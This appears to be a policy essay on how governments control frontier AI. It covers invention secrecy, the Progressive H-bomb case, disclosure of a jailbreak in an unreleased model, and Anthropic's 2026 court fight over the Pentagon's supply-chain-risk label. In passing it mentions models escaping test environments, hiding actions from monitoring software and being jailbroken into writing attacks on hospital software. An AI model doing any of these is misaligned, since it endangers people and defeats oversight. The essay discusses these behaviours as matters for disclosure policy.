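Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies inspect patent applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors can appeal an order to the Commerce secretary and claim compensation.

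Davida, the cryptographer who later dissented from the voluntary review, applied to patent an encryption device and in April 1978 received a secrecy order that barred him from discussing his work. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

In the 2017 fiscal year the patent office issued 132 new secrecy orders and lifted 28, leaving 5,784 in effect, according to figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. The total reached about 6,000 by the early 2020s. The office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year, so about one in 4,500 led to a new order in 2017. Only a minority of the orders restrict inventors who had no government money.

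The orders keep technical details out of published patents. It is much harder to judge whether they keep those details from foreign governments, because another country's engineers may make the same invention and outsiders can't see which inventions the orders cover.

For AI, the Act's main weakness is that it depends on a patent application. Officials could order Alder to keep a new training method secret if it applied to patent the method, but not if it treated the method as a trade secret and never applied. The Act is almost useless for model weights for the same reason, since a lab protects weights by guarding the file rather than patenting them. It also doesn't cover test results, because they aren't inventions.

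### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than either of these systems. It created a category called restricted data, which under the 1954 version covers information about designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons, producing their special materials, and using those materials to generate energy. This information is secret unless the government declassifies it. The government interprets the rule as covering even information that a private citizen works out without seeing a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret."

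The strongest test of that reading came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and relied on published sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The Energy Department obtained a copy before publication, and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine from printing it.

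On 9 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and he extended the ban later that month. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help another country build the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly banning the article would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

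His ban lasted just over six months. In May a researcher found a report containing sensitive details of bomb design on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the government's own weapons laboratory. On 16 September a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that included much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever decided whether the government can treat a private person's ideas as born secret.

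The law did a poor job of containing the idea behind the hydrogen bomb, which several people could work out independently. But building the bomb takes rare materials and large factories, and controls on those still worked after the idea was public. In AI, a training method is like the idea in Morland's article, because capable engineers at another lab may find it for themselves. Model weights are more like the finished weapon, since anyone who steals them needs only enough computers to run the model. Strict secrecy for weights could be worthwhile while a lab holds the only copies.

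Secrecy rules need to distinguish between kinds of test results. Reporting that a model broke out of its test environment in 12 of 600 attempts warns people about a danger without showing them how to exploit it, while a working jailbreak is closer to a set of instructions. A law that treated both as born secret would stop other labs from learning about a fault they might share. Congress has not created a restricted-data category for AI, although a model's answer could fall under the existing nuclear category if it revealed how to design a nuclear weapon.

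### A flaw in an unreleased model

Suppose a tester at an outside firm finds a jailbreak in a model that Alder plans to release in 30 days. The jailbreak makes the model write working attacks on hospital software. A quick check suggests the same jailbreak works on two models that other labs already sell. Alder can fix its model in 10 days. The other labs would need 20 days after learning of the problem.

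If attackers have a 1% chance of discovering the trick on any given day while it is secret, the chance that they find it within 20 days is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. Over 90 days, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>90</sup>, or about 60%.

| Who the tester tells | Who can repair their models | Chance that attackers learn the trick while the other labs' models are vulnerable | What the public learns |
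|---|---|---|---|
| Only Alder | Alder | About 60% over 90 days | Nothing |
| Alder and the other labs | All three labs | About 18% | Nothing |
| All three labs, then the public after 45 days | All three labs | About 18% | The flaw and the labs' response, after the repairs |
| Everyone immediately | All three labs | Close to 100% | The flaw, before the repairs |

Telling only Alder is the simplest choice and probably the one her contract requires. It would be enough if the flaw affected only Alder's model, which has no customers yet. But it leaves hospitals exposed through the other two models, and if Alder released its model without a proper repair, nobody else would know.

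Telling the other labs reduces that danger, though more people could then leak the trick. If the extra people doubled the daily risk to 2%, the chance over 20 days would rise to about 33%, still well below 60%. Alder may object that its rivals will learn what its unreleased model can do. The tester can mostly prevent this by sending them the trick but not Alder's test scores. Labs have some experience with such exchanges. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

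Publishing after a delay puts pressure on all three labs to finish their repairs. Security researchers have long done this with ordinary software. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle reported flaws, normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero gives companies 90 days. AI researchers have done something similar. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of odd-looking text designed to defeat open models' safeguards also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and they told the companies before publishing.

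Immediate publication makes sense if attackers are already using the trick, because hospitals then need the warning more than the labs need time. It could also make sense if Alder were about to publish the weights and refused to wait. Otherwise it would give attackers a working method up to 20 days before the other labs could block it.

The tester should therefore tell Alder the same day, and tell the other labs once she confirms that the jailbreak works on their models. She should publish after 45 days, leaving out its exact text. If she had instead found that Alder's model hides its actions from monitoring software, she could publish sooner, because a description of that fault gives outsiders less to misuse and other labs may need to look for it in their own models. Either way, she needs a contract, signed before the test begins, that lets her tell others, since Alder will have little reason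 to agree once she has found something embarrassing.

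## When a lab objects

A lab that disagrees with officials about a release, a training run or a disclosure can comply, comply and protest, negotiate, go to court or refuse. Its choice affects what it stands to lose and how much authority officials have the next time. Anthropic made most of these choices in its dealings with the US government in 2026, sometimes several at once.

### From complying to refusing

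A lab loses least by complying when the delay is short and it expects to need the officials' goodwill. OpenAI submitted Astra for voluntary government review and afterward called the process productive. But quiet compliance strengthens untested powers. If Alder, the invented lab, accepts a 30-day delay without asking for its legal basis, officials can cite its example to the next lab, and no judge decides whether they had the power to impose it.

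A lab that complies but protests still loses time and sales, but it avoids a penalty and puts its objections on record. Anthropic did this over Fable 5, and OpenAI did so over GPT-5.6. Officials keep their authority but have to defend it in public, which is harder if the lab has given facts that outsiders can check.

Negotiating requires a lab to make concessions and takes up its managers' time. It suits a lab that has something to trade. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made commitments about its safety committee to two attorneys general, and they let its restructuring proceed. Officials can negotiate terms that no statute would let them impose, but those terms bind only the lab that signed, so its competitors can carry on as before.

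Going to court is slow and public, and it can damage the lab's relationship with an agency it will deal with for years. Anthropic obtained a temporary order 17 days after suing the Pentagon, but waited 171 days for the same judge's final ruling, more than three times the 49-day lead imagined earlier for Alder's model. Officials have more at stake in court than in a negotiation, because a ruling can end a legally doubtful power or confirm it for use against every lab. They can sometimes avoid that risk by withdrawing the order before the court rules.

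A lab can lawfully refuse a request, though doing so may be expensive. Defying a binding order is much more dangerous, and no frontier lab appears to have done so openly. The closest well-known case is that of Lavabit, a small encrypted email company that a federal judge fined $5,000 a day in 2013 for failing to hand over its encryption keys in a usable form. Its founder, Ladar Levison, surrendered the keys after two days and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, largely because he had not raised his legal objections properly in the lower court. When a lab openly defies an order, officials must enforce it or back down, and if they back down, other labs will take their next order less seriously.

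### The limits Anthropic kept on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without human control. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the terms technically. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

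The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

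Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the law, not a supplier's terms, should limit what the military does. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. He also warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its limits on use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

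On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement covered Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military and is a major investor in Anthropic.

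A formal letter followed on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier Michael had written the four-page memo that was the basis for the designation. In it he called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then a judge had blocked most of the measures.

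### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which companies challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of the military code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, and a company can challenge that in a federal trial court. Section 4713 of the procurement code comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security, and challenges go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed a case in each court on 9 March.

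| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Trial court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the section 3252 designation and the directives from Trump and Hegseth |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Three judges refuse to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| 27 August | Trial court, San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | The panel upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

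The results differ partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this covers secret attacks and hacks, and that a company does not become a potential saboteur by arguing openly about a contract.

Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority in Washington took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic's motives don't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. ETV Bharat's *US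 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her objection is strong because the majority's reading could cover every frontier lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The majority also has a point, because a model that refuses a task during a military operation can endanger soldiers, whatever its developer intended. That risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of software that contractors build for the Pentagon. It doesn't justify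 Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, which his own lawyers conceded no statute authorised.

### Retaliation

A company that claims First Amendment retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

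Lin found that Anthropic had met all three requirements. Hegseth had accused the company in his post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as a reason for the higher risk. The government argued that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin rejected this argument because the Pentagon had accepted the usage limits for two years and had recorded no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

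The government usually has more freedom when it acts as a buyer. Courts then weigh its interest in running its operations against the contractor's right to speak, a test known as *Pickering* balancing after a 1968 Supreme Court case. Lin held that the test didn't apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went far beyond ending a contract. She would have ruled for Anthropic under it too.

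The Washington panel rejected the retaliation claim. Its majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but said section 4713 did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. Officials who want to punish a lab may learn from the two cases to hide their motives. Lin had unusually direct evidence in angry public posts, and a lab would find it much harder to prove retaliation by an official who stayed quiet and wrote a dry technical memo.

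### Fair procedure

Lin also held that Anthropic had a right to be heard before the government acted. The designation damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and those two harms together entitled it to due process under the Fifth Amendment. Unless there was a real emergency, officials had to notify the company, show it their unclassified evidence and let it reply. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

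A hearing might have changed the result, because the memo's main concern was mistaken. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael repeated that Anthropic might shut off Claude. A week later, he submitted a second declaration that discussed only the risk in future updates.

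Hegseth also skipped steps that section 3252 and the Pentagon's own rules require. He did not explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

Section 4713 itself requires notice and a chance to reply, except in urgent cases. Anthropic says Hegseth bypassed these requirements. According to its petition, the majority considered any failure to comply harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" his decision. That reasoning is hard to defend because it protects a company least when the official has already made up his mind. Lin had rejected a similar argument in August, reasoning that Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

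### Deference on national security

Judges know less about military risks than the Pentagon does, and they usually give its predictions a good deal of weight. When the Washington panel refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

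Lin accepted that she owed the government deference but examined whether its behaviour matched its fears. Officials had considered calling Anthropic essential to defence, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work. She thought none of this was consistent with a real belief that the company might sabotage its own models.

The two courts also judged measures of different breadth. The Washington case concerned what the Pentagon and its contractors use for defence work, where the Pentagon's judgement deserves the most weight. Lin's case included a ban that extended to agencies with no military role and to private deals unconnected with the armed forces. An oversight body that wants judges to defer to it should therefore tailor its order closely to the danger it has identified.

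### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its supporters included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government replied that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). News reports up to 4 December did not mention a decision.

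In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Other agencies can still buy it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the boycott, but it does not require any agency to buy Claude.

### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

Lin's ruling protects what Anthropic and its executives said about AI. She did not decide whether Claude's answers are speech, and she left open the company's separate claims that the government discriminated against it because of the content or viewpoint of its speech. A lab challenging an order against a model would have to rely on older decisions about software and social media.

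A lab could argue that the First Amendment protects its model as a form of code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits model weights less well, since people don't read billions of numbers to learn an author's ideas. Courts also let the government regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the program was partly speech.

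The lab could also claim the model's answers as its own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expressive, and a lab makes comparable choices when it trains a model to answer in a certain way. But the lab doesn't know what the model will say to a particular user. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of a lawsuit brought by the mother of a boy who had died by suicide.

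Users' rights may be a better basis for a lab's objection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political mail, even though the foreign senders might have had no constitutional rights. A similar argument for a model's users would not require a court to decide whether the model or its lab is speaking.

Whether a court upheld the order would depend largely on the reason for it. A court would probably accept a well-supported order stopping Alder from releasing a model because it writes working attacks on hospital software, since officials would be regulating what the model can do. It would almost certainly reject an order issued because the model's answers criticise the president, since that suppresses a viewpoint. An order issued because a model explains biology well enough to be dangerous falls somewhere between the two,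 because the dangerous ability consists of giving people information.

A law requiring approval before release could also be challenged under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unlawful. If judges treated models like films, a system in which the NSA alone approved releases would be hard to defend. Anthropic's draft bill, which requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge, comes much closer to that standard.

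A lab ordered to change a model could argue that code is a form of speech and that the order therefore compels it to speak. Apple made this argument in 2016, after the FBI obtained an order for it to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The government found another way into the phone and dropped the matter before any appeals court could rule. Anthropic could have made the same argument if the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act to demand a version of Claude without its limits.

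No court has settled any of these questions for a frontier model. An order to stop a training run would probably be the hardest to challenge on free speech grounds, because the lab has not yet produced anything for an audience. Informal requests are also largely untested. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. A lab that held back a release after a call from an official could try to extend that rule, but it would have to prove that the call was a threat and that the release was speech.

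### Who should have the last word

The Trump administration prefers companies to police themselves. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and officials still took that view in October 2026. Critics usually say that a company can ignore a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Officials reply that they can verify compliance and prosecute wrongdoing under existing law. The larger problem is that the administration departs from its own principle when it objects to a lab's decisions. It ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 from foreigners, and Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose.

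Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair and clear process. Critics could reply that its draft bill sets the threshold so high that the power would rarely apply. The company can answer that it has seen what officials do with vaguer powers. There is little contradiction between asking for government control over releases and refusing the Pentagon's terms, though some see one. Pfizer needs official approval to sell its drugs, but in 2016 it restricted their sale to stop prisons from using them in executions. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he claimed only the right to decide what Anthropic would supply.

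OpenAI supports mandatory national testing, but does not want the testers to block releases or the government to pick customers. Keeping the government from picking customers would protect them from political favouritism, but if testers can't block releases, a lab could still release a model that had just failed its tests. Supporters of OpenAI's position can reply that a bad result would expose the lab to lawsuits and action by other agencies, though that depends on somebody publishing the result.

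Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, worries more about the state than about the labs. He fears that a government that decides who may build and use frontier AI could end up with a monopoly on the most powerful technology of its time, and that citizens could do little to resist if the government misused it. In 2025 he proposed that governments license private bodies to certify labs. Labs could choose to be certified in return for some protection from lawsuits. Critics point out that private certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. Under his proposal, the government could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, but this might come too late if the first sign of carelessness were a disaster.

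### Knowledge and the cost of delay

These positions rest partly on different beliefs about who understands a model best. The Pentagon case supports the labs, since a senior official misunderstood how Claude worked and the company could have corrected him in an afternoon. The accidents of summer 2026 weaken the labs' case, because OpenAI took weeks to learn what its agent had done on an Australian government website, and Anthropic's audits missed serious problems in its own models. Labs know more about how they built a system, but officials may know more about who would use it in an attack and what they would target. That favours giving government testers real access, whoever makes the final decision.

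The parties also weigh delay differently. Labs think first of lost sales, while their critics think first of third parties a faulty model might harm. Supporters of light regulation reply that patients and businesses also lose when a useful model arrives late, and that delay gives China more time. Making every lab wait equally long would be fairer commercially but would not help patients, who need testers to work quickly.

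### Favouritism and retaliation

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supported Ball's fear about government power. He joined a brief on the company's side, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so the OpenAI employees were defending a competitor whose loss could have benefited their employer.

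Defenders of a statutory power to block releases reply that a good law would require findings, reasons and a hearing. But section 3252 required a written finding, consideration of milder measures and a report to Congress, and Hegseth met those requirements with little more than standard phrases. Legal safeguards worked in San Francisco because a judge enforced them within a month, but they did much less for Anthropic in Washington. A law on frontier models would therefore need to require officials to give reasons and also specify how closely judges should examine them.

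A Trump-aligned think tank urged the Washington court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the threat that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). A company that describes its technology as potentially catastrophic can hardly expect officials to treat it as an ordinary supplier. But the warnings support close supervision of all frontier labs equally, not only Anthropic.

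Personal history can make supervision harder. Michael, whose memo Lin found baseless, now leads the Super Intelligence Force's committee on incident reporting. Anthropic may hesitate to tell that committee about an embarrassing failure, and if Michael recommends action against the company, many people will doubt his motives even when he is right. He could avoid both problems by leaving Anthropic's cases to someone else.

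### Labs' support for regulation

A lab that asks for regulation may be trying to burden its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Amodei replied that many of Anthropic's customers are start-ups, so it would gain nothing by harming them. He added that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

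His reply is more convincing about small start-ups than about rivals of Anthropic's own size. Some compliance costs, such as an annual audit, are similar for every large developer, so they take up a larger share of revenue at a company that has just passed $500 million than at one earning a hundred times as much. Opposing regulation can be just as self-interested as supporting it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of a political group that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

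Motives are a poor guide to whether a proposal is good, since almost everyone who understands the subject has money or a career in it. What the rule would cost the lab that proposes it is a more useful question. OpenAI already runs the kind of training monitoring that it wants California to require, so the rule would add less to its costs than to those of a rival without such monitoring. The rule might also have led to earlier detection of the attack on Hugging Face, so legislators have reason to adopt it even if it gives OpenAI an advantage.
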